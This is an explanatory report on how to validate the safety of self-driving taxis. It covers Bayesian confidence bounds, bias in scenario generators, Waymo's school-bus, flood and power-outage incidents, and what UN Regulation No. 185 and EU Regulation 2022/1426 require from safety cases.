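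Conservative Bayesian inference uses a limited statement that engineers can defend, such as "we are 80% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε", instead of a full prior distribution. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider every prior that fits such a statement and report the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

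Suppose the company wants to claim that the rate is at most p, and its taxis have driven n hours without a failure. In the worst case, a good car is exactly as bad as the statement allows, with rate ε, and a bad car is only just bad enough to break the claim, with a rate slightly above p. These two cars are the hardest to tell apart. With θ now standing for the prior confidence, the confidence in the claim is

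C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the parked van, p is one avoidable collision per 400,000 hours. Let ε be 6 per 10 million hours, the rate calculated with the higher exposure figure. The table shows how many hours the taxis must drive without an avoidable parked-van collision to give 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that the rate is no higher than ε | Hours needed |
|---|---|
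| 50% | 1,550,000 |
| 80% | 820,000 |
| 90% | 390,000 |
| No prior, using the 3/n rule | 1,200,000 |

A strong prior saves two-thirds of the driving, while a weak one requires more driving than the 3/n rule. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of confidence have different meanings. With a prior of 95%, the company would need no road hours, so an assessor should examine the prior more closely than any other number in the calculation.

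The 2020 paper suggests that the prior confidence could come from simulation, from formal checks of simple safety subsystems, and from how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. The parked-van company could not yet claim 80%, because its 5,000 ordinary tests cannot rule out a rate ten times as high as ε. The company also has to allow for the simulator being wrong.

Like the 3/n rule, the calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests to use the software version that the claim covers. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) deals with a change of surroundings, such as the same car moving from winter to summer, but leaves software changes to future work. In its example, adverse situations make up 14% of the total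 in winter and 9% in summer, which makes the researchers 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter situations count as much as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the remaining doubt about summer.

The taxi company's road record should also show whether the car braked for nobody or failed to brake for someone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only that a failure occurred, an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing detail may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

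In *Sim2Val*, Nvidia researchers Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs no prior. They run the same situations in simulation and on the road, measure how closely the results correlate, and use many extra simulated runs to estimate the real-world average more precisely. With a correlation of 0.9 and plenty of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls by about 80%, so the company would need only about a fifth as many real runs for the same precision. This works well for quantities measured in every run, such as how far from the pedestrian the car stops. Luo and colleagues do not apply it to rare failures, and if no real run ends in a collision, the company has no real collisions to correlate with the simulated ones.

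## Finding and limiting bias in the scenario generator

Generator bias is a systematic difference between the situations a generator produces and those the system will meet. Importance weights can correct for deliberate bias, such as the additional late appearances in the parked-van tests, but not for a type of event the generator never produces.

### A hazard that never appears in the tests

Suppose delivery workers sometimes walk backwards out from behind a van, pulling a loaded trolley. Every pedestrian in the company's generator walks forwards. Release 14 predicts that people will move in the direction they are facing, so it expects the worker to go back behind the van, and it brakes too late in 20% of these events. They make up 0.05% of all the occasions on which someone steps out from behind a van, so they add

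0.05% × 20% = 0.01%, or 1 failure in 10,000 events.

The additional 10 in 100,000 is five times the company's estimate of 2 in 100,000, and brings the true rate to 12 in 100,000. Running 100 times as many tests would reduce the random variation in the estimate from about 20% to 2%, but the estimate would stay at 2 in 100,000.

A taxi meets about 4,000 parked-van events in 10 million miles, so the expected number of avoidable collisions over that distance rises from 0.08 to 0.48. The company would still meet its target of one, but a hazard nobody knew about would have used up 40% of the allowance.

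If m is the share of real events that the generator cannot produce, f the failure rate in those events and r the failure rate in all the others, the overall rate is

(1 − m)r + mf.

Generated tests can estimate only r, the failure rate in the kinds of events that the generator can produce. The company doesn't know f, the failure rate in the kinds it can't produce, but it can put a limit on m, the share of real events that are of those kinds, by checking recordings. If f is 20%, m has to be below 0.01% to keep the missing part of the failure rate, m × f, below 2 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, the company would need to check 30,000 randomly chosen real events and find none of a kind that the generator can't produce.

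This gap is easier to find. There is a 95% chance that a worker with a trolley will appear at least once in 6,000 real events, and 100 taxis driving day and night would meet that many events in about 250 days. It takes 30,000 events to reach the same chance of a collision with one. The company will therefore probably discover the hazard much sooner if someone looks for unfamiliar events, including those in which nothing went wrong.

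### What generators leave out

A generator trained on recordings will rarely produce events that are rare in those recordings. Zhou and colleagues call this the "curse of rarity", a term they take from earlier work. A set of 2,000 recorded parked-van events has a 37% chance of containing no worker with a trolley, and a model trained on only one or two such cases may treat them as noise. Waymo says most simulation models in the industry learn only from road data that companies collect themselves. This was one reason it built its own world model on Genie 3.

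When a generator searches for scenarios, the score it uses matters more than the data. Stoler and colleagues compared collisions from the SEAL generator with those from SEAL plus RCG, their method of choosing paths that resemble real crashes. SEAL alone produced more collisions in which one car hit the other squarely from the side or along its line of travel, while adding RCG produced more glancing impacts and near misses. Of the 117 unsafe behaviours the researchers labelled in the real crash scenes, 83 were failures to act, such as a cyclist riding on without reacting. A search that rewards increasingly aggressive driving is unlikely to concentrate on inattention.

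A score based on impact speed would also push the parked-van search away from the delivery worker. If most collisions with the worker happen at low speed on narrow streets, each of those ranks below a fast collision with a slow walker.

Filters can remove strange but real events. SEAL's original measure of realism penalised road users who left the road. Stoler and colleagues dropped the penalty because vehicles often leave the road in real crashes. They also left out crash videos with poor images, which may have introduced a different bias. If much of that footage was filmed at night or in heavy rain, they lost crashes in conditions where a car's cameras also perform poorly. In the parked-van tests, an engineer might reasonably add a rule that rejects any pedestrian who moves backwards, because the tracking software has usually got the person's direction wrong, but the rule would also delete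 every worker who walks backwards with a trolley.

Language models tend to repeat stories that are common in their training text. If the company asks for 1,000 parked-van scenarios, it may get hundreds of children chasing balls and no trolleys. Adding documents to the prompt helps only if they mention the hazard. Hodge and colleagues gave their model such documents, but they acknowledge that an ODD specification may not capture every possible scenario. Their second model, the critic, can reject an impossible layout, but it is unlikely to detect that a whole type of scenario is missing if both models learned from similar text.

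### Tests that are too close to the software

Generators that search for failures adapt their tests to the software version being tested. CAT and SEAL, for example, use up to five earlier runs of the same simulated driver to choose the other vehicle's path. If the company stores those tests and the next release brakes earlier, the other vehicle may arrive where the car no longer goes, and the new release then passes without having avoided anything.

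The several hundred slow-walker collisions from the company's optimiser have the same problem. Once engineers have fixed the fault in release 14 that caused them, release 15 may pass all of these tests, but almost none of them would expose a different fault. The company should keep the old tests to check that the fault hasn't returned, and run a new search on each release.

Bias in the generator is harder to deal with when the generator shares training data with the driving system. Suppose the driving system handles 5% of event types badly and the generator omits 5% of all event types. If the two gaps are unrelated, only 0.25% of types are both badly handled and untested. If the same missing recordings caused both gaps, the figure could be as high as 5%, which is 20 times as high, and the tests would not reveal it. Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic carry this risk because they derive from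 the same underlying model.

Much of the research has a similar limitation. In the RCG experiment, the simulated drivers trained on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. Stoler and colleagues also used this dataset for the first stage of training their model of unsafe behaviour and took all seven sets of test scenes from it. The experiment can show that one training method works better than another on this kind of traffic, but not how well either would work in situations the dataset lacks.

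If a company uses one generator for both training and testing, the two sets of scenarios can share the same biases even if no scenario appears twice. Suppose every simulated pedestrian pauses for half a second at the corner of a van. Software trained on these scenarios may learn to brake at the pause. It will then do well on new scenarios from the same generator but worse on the street, where many people don't pause.

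### The same driver on different generators' tests

The RCG experiment is a rare measurement of how much the choice of generator matters. The researchers used several generators to make each of 100 ordinary scenes dangerous, then ran the same simulated drivers through every set. One driver only replayed the path from the original recording, without reacting to anything. The others were learned models trained with different generators, including GOOSE, which uses reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of scenes that each driver completed.

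| Driver | GOOSE tests | CAT tests | SEAL tests | SEAL + RCG tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | 59 | 18 | 32 | 47 |
| Trained without dangerous scenes | 41 | 32 | 31 | 35 |
| Trained with GOOSE | 36 | 26 | 26 | 33 |
| Trained with CAT | 37 | 33 | 32 | 36 |
| Trained with SEAL | 39 | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| Trained with SEAL + RCG | 46 | 38 | 38 | 42 |

Identical driving scored 59% on one generator's tests and 18% on another's. The ranking of the drivers also changed, with the replayed car beating every learned driver on GOOSE's tests and losing to all of them on CAT's. It probably lost on CAT's tests because CAT uses earlier runs to aim the other vehicle, and a car that never changes its path is easy to hit. A pass rate on "critical scenarios" therefore means little unless the company also names the generator, and a second generator may give a very different figure.

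The results don't clearly show that drivers do better on tests from the generator used to train them. Drivers trained with GOOSE completed fewer of GOOSE's scenes than drivers that had never trained on a dangerous scene, and those trained with SEAL did slightly better on CAT's tests than those trained with CAT. This is mildly reassuring about overlap between training and testing, but many of the differences are within the variation between training runs. The learned drivers also completed only about half of the ordinary scenes, so they may have been too weak to learn a generator's patterns, and a commercial system could be better at learning them.

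### Checking a generator against real incidents

The most direct check is to set aside some real incidents before anyone builds or adjusts the generator, then test whether it can produce a scenario close to each one. Replaying the incidents and counting how many the car passes would test the car, not the generator. If the generator can do this for all of 200 randomly chosen incidents, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of such incidents it cannot produce.

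When Waymo compared its test set with events from the road, a quarter of the 419 simulated collisions matched no scenario. A company that finds such gaps should fill them, but the incidents that revealed them are then no longer independent evidence, so it has to collect new ones for the next check. Waymo says its world model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. A company with a similar tool could use footage from other people's cars to test events its own fleet has never encountered.

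Comparing failure rates is a weaker check, partly because small samples of real driving seldom contain rare failures. Zhao and colleagues also point out that real and simulated rates can match even when the failures are quite different, so engineers need to compare the failures themselves as well as the rates.

### Independent generators and planted faults

A second generator can find faults that the first one missed, and the overlap between their results can be used to estimate how many remain. Suppose the first finds 12 faults in a software release, the second finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. The second has then found two-thirds of the first one's faults. If its 10 faults are also two-thirds of all the faults in the release, the total is 10 ÷ (2/3) = 15. The two lists contain 14 different faults, so about one is still missing.

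This estimate depends on the generators being independent. If both find the same easy faults, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither generator can trigger. CAT and SEAL, for instance, choose from paths proposed by the same type of prediction model, so using both would not reveal a movement that the model never proposes. The company would do better to compare its optimiser with scenarios that a different team has written from crash reports.

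Planted faults test the search more directly. One team adds 20 faults to copies of the software, and another team, which doesn't know what they are, runs the usual tests. If the tests find 16, the observed detection rate is 80%, with a 95% lower bound of about 60%. But these figures apply only to faults like the planted ones. If all 20 make the car brake late for people who walk forwards, the result doesn't show how well the tests find faults that affect people who walk backwards.

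A search that finds no faults is weaker evidence if the generator can't trigger some kinds of fault. If the search detects 80% of the faults that the generator can trigger, but half of the likely faults are of kinds it can't, the overall detection rate is only 40%. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing then reduces a 20% chance of a serious fault to 13%, whereas an overall detection rate of 80% would reduce it to 4.8%. Past recalls and bug reports are a good source of faults to plant, because they don't depend on what the first team can imagine.

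### Expert review and feedback from operation

Experts can name a missing hazard without any data. Somebody who unloads vans for a living would probably mention the trolley within minutes. Rahmani and colleagues call edge cases found this way "knowledge-driven" and consider them a largely overlooked complement to those found in datasets. However, experts can rarely say how often a hazard occurs.

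Hodge and colleagues argue that relying on people or fixed rules restricts the variety of scenarios a language model can produce. This objection is fair when experts decide what counts as realistic, but less so when they add new types of event. Reviewers can also check a realism filter by examining a random sample of the scenarios it rejected. If ten out of 200 could really happen, roughly 5% of the filter's rejections are wrong. Out of 30,000 rejected scenarios, the company should have kept about 1,500.

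Once the taxis are on the road, they can report events that the software mispredicted. Release 14 mispredicts every worker who walks backwards but hits only one in five, so recording large prediction errors as well as collisions gives the company five times as many chances to notice the problem. Rahmani and colleagues describe "online" detection methods that pick out unusual situations during driving, so the company doesn't have to store hours of ordinary traffic. However, feedback from operation reveals a hazard only after the public has been exposed to it.

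### Waymo's school-bus recall

On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a software update that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes treated itself as an obstruction and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

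Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, its engineers identified the cause in October, and all affected cars had new software by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks before the update was complete. That is about one citation per 1.5 million miles, which is rare enough that a fairly large random sample of simulated driving could contain no such event.

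Waymo doesn't say in the recall report whether its tests before the release included a stopped school bus. Even if they did, some ordinary testing choices could have hidden the fault. A run that ended as soon as the car stopped would have counted as a pass, because the mistake came afterwards. A search for collisions would have given the event a low score, because the car hit nobody. A fixed set of scenarios from before August might have contained few such encounters, since the features had caused no known problem until the predictions changed.

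Incidents continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. A simulation in which the assistant always answers correctly cannot produce this failure, however many buses it contains. The tests have to include wrong and late answers at the rates measured in real requests.

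In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, and said most of the incidents happened after November 2025 (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The investigators have not yet established why. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

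### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. This procedure had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

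*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

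A car tested alone at one dark traffic light would probably have passed, but such a test leaves out how many cars ask for help at the same time. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose that all of them are on duty, that each request takes a minute to answer and that 1,000 cars are on the road. If each car asks for help after every 20 minutes of driving, the assistants can keep up. If each car, running the same software, asks after every ten minutes, they can't, and the queue grows until about 300 cars are standing still at any moment, each for more than four minutes.

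A writer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each vehicle as independent. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The system under test in a safety case therefore has to include the remote assistants and the rest of the fleet.

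Waymo's account mentions the smaller outages but no earlier test of a citywide one, so outsiders can't tell whether the company simulated one and got the wrong answer or never simulated one at all. The company has since changed its system so that it can tell the whole fleet about an outage, and cars at dark traffic lights no longer need to request help. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage roads and phone networks, so a test that repeats only the December power cut would miss much of the problem.

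### A flood on a faster road

A generator can include a hazard but miss the combination of conditions in which the vehicle handles it badly. In February 2026, Waymo published a sample from its world model showing a flooded suburban cul-de-sac. On April 20, an empty Waymo car encountered floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down, but drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as slowing without stopping for potentially impassable water on higher-speed roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022.

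Neither the announcement nor the recall report shows whether Waymo had tested its driving software in simulated floods. If it had simulated floods only on quiet streets like the one in the sample, a coverage table would still have listed flooding as tested. Pairing each type of hazard with each type of road, as in combinatorial testing, would have added a test of flooding on a fast road.

Engineers who choose scenarios for their strangeness can easily overlook ordinary ones. Waymo's samples also include a lion and a tumbleweed the size of a car, but another of its recalls in 2026 was for software that, according to NHTSA, could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed.

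## What UN and European approval rules require

In the EU, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. If the company wants to offer its taxi there, an assessor must decide whether the 20,000 parked-van runs are good enough evidence. EU Regulation 2022/1426 has applied to such decisions since 2022. UN Regulation No. 185 will cover more countries and more kinds of vehicle but was not yet in force in early December 2026.

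### When UN Regulation No. 185 takes effect

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two texts on automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they share most of their technical content but differ in legal effect. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, and countries that apply it accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template for national rules under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should start a process to adopt all or part of GTR No. 26, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't.

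After the June vote, Regulation No. 185 still has to pass a six-month objection period, which the United Nations (2026) opened with a notice to the members of the 1958 agreement dated July 30. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect when the period ends, around January 30, 2027. It will not bind a country that has objected, and a country that agrees with it can still choose to apply it later. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would be in force in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation No. 185.

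| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Open to objections | Approved as a template |
| Systems covered | Fully automated vehicles in three listed uses | Any ADS, including one that can hand control back to a driver | The same kinds of ADS |
| Who has to comply | Manufacturers seeking EU approval | Manufacturers seeking approval in a country that applies it | Nobody, until a country makes national rules from it |

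Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the approval process in every country, but it also means that one lenient assessor could let a poorly tested car into many markets. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN discussions, reports that the Swiss delegate asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply in countries that receive an approved vehicle. The British delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country could therefore admit an approved vehicle without having anyone qualified to judge its safety case.

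### Auditing the company and its simulator

A co-chair of the group that drafted the two texts said they rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring. The assessor therefore mostly examines evidence that the manufacturer has produced.

The audit of the safety management system checks how the company handles risk, from design until the last car is taken out of service. For the parked-van tests, an auditor might ask who can change the generator, and whether engineers set the rule for which collisions count as avoidable before they saw the results. The auditor might also ask what the company does when a street recording shows something the generator can't produce, such as the worker walking backwards with a trolley.

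The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, complained in February that the draft GTR did not specify how often audits take place or clearly define the qualifications auditors need. The draft also required an independent review of the safety case without specifying whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company.

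The assessor then examines the simulator, track and roads used for testing. The Alliance called the draft's rules on simulator credibility "extremely prescriptive", partly because they covered the qualifications of the people who run the simulator. It wanted assessors to focus on whether the simulator's results are reliable. Comparisons between simulated and track runs are better evidence of that than a training certificate, but an assessor will see only a limited number of them, and they may not reveal a mistake such as a detection delay that an untrained engineer set by hand.

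The Alliance's other complaint, that the draft gave no benchmark for how much validation is sufficient, is harder to answer. If the company measures a false-pass rate of 3.3%, it can't look up whether that is acceptable. Qualifying the simulator under ISO/PAS 34506 would help with this part of the application, but the company would still have to argue that the error is small enough for its claim.

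### What a careful driver would have done

The safety case must show that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Neither requirement sets a numerical pass mark for the parked-van tests. The Alliance objected that nobody can yet measure this standard, and quoted NHTSA's statement that the necessary data, methods and metrics do not exist.

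The choice of model driver can change whether the taxi passes. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 40 km/h when the pedestrian appears 12 m ahead. A model driver who is going the same speed and takes half a second to start braking also hits the pedestrian, so the taxi has done no worse. A model driver who had already slowed to 30 km/h beside the vans stops in time, so the taxi fails.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed explanation of the standard leaves this choice to the manufacturer, who should explain how it applies the idea of a careful driver. The proposal does not presume that any one approach is better. Waymo's attentive-driver model would be one candidate. The assessor should ask what the model driver does before the pedestrian appears, because a benchmark that starts at that moment can't show that the taxi was going too fast.

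The draft GTR also required that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance considers this impossible to guarantee because road users behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. A footnote in the draft acknowledges that causation is complicated. In the parked-van case, the assessor would have to decide whether the collision was caused by the pedestrian stepping out or by the taxi's speed.

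### Who decides what coverage is reasonable

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a checklist from the test-software vendor Foretellix, quotes the regulation's main passages on coverage. The manufacturer must explain how its tests give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide what is reasonable. The manufacturer therefore proposes its own target, and the assessor decides whether to accept it.

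(The checklist seems to mix paragraph numbers from the two texts. The draft GTR deals with confirmatory tests in paragraph 6.3.3 and the UN regulation in 8.3.3, so the numbers differ by two. A safety case should take its references from the regulation itself, UN document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137.)

The tests must cover nominal situations (nothing is wrong), critical situations, and failures (part of the system has broken down). The manufacturer must generate all three using data-driven, knowledge-driven and stochastic methods. For the parked van, it could presumably do this with recorded traffic, a hazard analysis and random sampling. A set of 20,000 tests from a single optimiser would not meet the requirement, however many collisions it contained.

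An annex allows the company to measure coverage both by the scenarios it ran and by the behaviour the ADS showed in them. The two measures can differ considerably, because a run that the taxi passes without reacting counts towards coverage of the scenario but not of braking.

In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on how to judge coverage. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) lists its four bases:

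- the operating environment, such as daylight, darkness or a low sun;
- behavioural competencies, such as slowing down beside parked vans;
- types of scenario, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a vehicle;
- compliance with the rules of the road.

According to a footnote to the proposal, no single one of these can robustly document coverage. The Commission also wants assessors to consider how the four depend on one another. Suppose the company tests slowing beside vans only by day, and braking for pedestrians only at night. It has covered 100% of the light conditions and 100% of the behaviours, but only two of the four combinations. The taxi might fail to slow down beside vans at night, when its sensors have more trouble detecting them.

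The Commission did not propose a minimum number of tests. In a separate proposal, it encouraged manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total, and it removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is understandable, because a shuttle on one fixed route needs fewer kinds of scenario than a taxi in a large city. But a company can make a weak target look reasonable by merging scenario types or leaving conditions off its list. The Alliance has the opposite worry, that without a benchmark for "sufficient", an assessor could always ask for more tests, which would create "an infinite test space".

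The company can guard against both problems by linking its target to a claim. For example, to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 for each light condition, the 3/n rule means it needs about 3,000 representative passes in each. It also needs a simulator accurate enough for those passes to count as evidence. An assessor can check that calculation even though the regulation doesn't require it.

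### Combining simulation, track and road tests

The assessor has to judge coverage across all three kinds of testing together. A gap in one can be acceptable if another fills it. For instance, the company could test daylight and darkness in simulation and low sun on the track, and report that it had covered all three light conditions.

That total would hide two weaknesses. Twelve track runs in low sun without a collision would show only that the failure rate is below about 22%, at 95% confidence, while thousands of simulated runs by day would support a far lower limit. The company also wouldn't have run simulated and track tests in any of the same conditions, so it couldn't compare their results. Some overlap between the three kinds of testing is necessary, even though it adds nothing to combined coverage.

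Road testing is one of the three kinds of test that the assessor considers, and recordings from the road are the best source for exposure. Foretellix therefore goes too far when it says that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. A mileage total alone is still weak evidence of coverage, because 100,000 miles may include very few pedestrians stepping out from behind vans.

### Confirmatory tests

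Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. Under the Commission's proposed guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor may choose scenarios based on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For example, if a taxi's ODD excludes snow, the assessor could check that the taxi detects snow and stops safely.

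A small sample can miss a problem. Suppose the assessor picks 20 of the company's 20,000 simulated passes at random and repeats them on a track. If 3.3% of the simulated passes are false, the chance that at least one of the 20 will fail is about 49%. If 1% are false, the chance is about 18%. The assessor would do better to include runs in which the taxi barely stopped in time, along with some chosen at random.

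The Commission's proposal would also allow virtual confirmatory tests, as long as they stay within what the simulator can do. Repeating the 20 scenarios in the company's own simulator would show whether the company had reported its results correctly. It would not expose false passes, because the simulator would probably make the same mistakes. New scenarios in that simulator could still reveal a fault in the taxi if the simulator can reproduce it.

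### Monitoring after approval

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report to the authority. The draft GTR separated significant occurrences from critical ones, with thresholds that included an injury needing medical attention and damage that required towing. The Alliance objected that someone buying a bandage or a car having a broken sensor could meet these thresholds. The thresholds may also exclude events that would help find faults. If a taxi mispredicts what a delivery worker will do and narrowly misses them, nobody is injured and nothing needs towing, so the company has to look for such events itself.

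In October 2026 the Commission presented research on indicators that could give earlier warnings, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The research used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of everyday driving. The best indicator, following distance, would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because crashes are rare, most of its alarms on the road would still be false. Following distance also does not measure the risk from a pedestrian hidden behind a van, so the taxi company would need other indicators, such as how long its cars take to detect a half-hidden person.

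Other papers from the same meeting concern gaps in the regulation. The UK found that some requirements for manufacturers have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Until someone corrects this, the company should check its safety case against both the requirements and the assessment provisions. The UK also suggested considering new requirements for how an ADS performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive, which was part of what went wrong in the San Francisco power cut. Japan asked for work on systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, because their decisions are hard to explain and their failures hard to reproduce.

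The guidance is also unfinished. Its latest version, GRVA-26-09/Rev.1, was due to go to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 could therefore take effect about two months before assessors have an agreed interpretation. Even after adoption, the guidance's examples would be optional under a proposed introduction, and assessors would judge each safety case on its own merits.

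### EU Regulation 2022/1426

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* already sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a defined area, driving between fixed points on a set route, and parking automatically in designated facilities. A city taxi would come under the first. The Commission has since amended the regulation, so a new safety case should cite the current consolidated version, dated March 24, 2026.

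The EU regulation relies more on listed scenarios than the UN one does. It contains a minimum set of traffic scenarios, with parameters for manufacturers and authorities to use, and also covers scenarios outside that set. The manufacturer must show how it identified the scenarios relevant to its vehicle and why it chose its test tools. This partly answers the French ministry's objection to fixed lists, since a company must do more than pass the minimum set.

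The regulation's definition of critical scenarios includes both unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability and ordinary weaknesses of the system. It gives "low sunlight glaring cameras" as an example, so the taxi company could hardly argue that a low sun was unforeseeable.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rules for assessing the safety case and explains how authorities should test vehicles. The authority spot-checks whether the argument is understandable and logical, and whether the company has put it into practice. It also checks that the validation plans are robust and complete, for example that they give "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios. Authorities may set minimum coverage thresholds, but the rule doesn't specify any.

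The regulation has separate criteria for assessing simulation tools, which it calls virtual toolchains. The Joint Research Centre's steps for validating a simulator are voluntary guidance for meeting these criteria. The company must also let the authority inspect its confidential analysis, and keep that material for ten years after it stops making the vehicle. In practice, the company should store the generator version and random seeds with the 20,000 results, so that an assessor can reproduce any run years later.

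The authority must also carry out or require physical tests. It tests selected functions and simulates faults in individual components on a track, and it checks the vehicle's overall behaviour in real traffic. It must also test some critical scenarios, which can include an object that is hard to detect, a lost connection or an absent remote operator. A spot check of the parked-van case could therefore combine a half-hidden dummy with a remote assistant who doesn't answer.

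### The EU's targets for risk

The EU regulation requires proof that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The taxi company therefore can't use excellent results on lane changes to make up for poor results beside parked vans.

The overall figure usually quoted from the 2022 text is one death per 10 million hours of operation. It is indicative, not a legal limit, and the company should check it against the consolidated version before designing a test programme around it. At an average of 25 mph, it equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for human drivers in the RAND calculation. It matches the less strict end of Nvidia's suggested range, so showing directly that the taxi meets it would again take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 taxis driving day and night.

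The company's own parked-van target was one avoidable collision per 400,000 hours, which allows 25 in 10 million hours. To stay within one death in that time, no more than one in 25 of those collisions could be fatal, even if the taxis never killed anyone in any other way. A target for one scenario can look strict and still use up the entire allowance for deaths. The safety case should estimate the chance of death in each kind of collision and add up the expected deaths across all scenarios.

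### Eriksson's criticism and the case for monitoring

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that the EU's approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how self-driving vehicles behave. Regulators limit where a vehicle can drive, test its overall behaviour rather than its internal mechanisms, and leave the remaining uncertainty to road tests and monitoring after sale. Eriksson argues that this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment.

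The statistics support much of this criticism. No realistic test programme can directly show, before the first sale, a rate as low as one death per 10 million hours, and no generator can produce hazards that nobody has thought of. Some uncertainty therefore remains when the vehicles enter public roads, and pedestrians cannot avoid the resulting risk by choosing another taxi, as passengers can. In the school-bus recall, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event only after most of the fleet had received the faulty release.

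Regulators can reply that waiting for certainty would keep automated vehicles off the road indefinitely, including any that would prevent deaths. Mandatory monitoring at least gives authorities evidence about performance that no test before approval could. The monitoring's value depends on how quickly the company finds and fixes a fault, and on how many cars are driving in the meantime.

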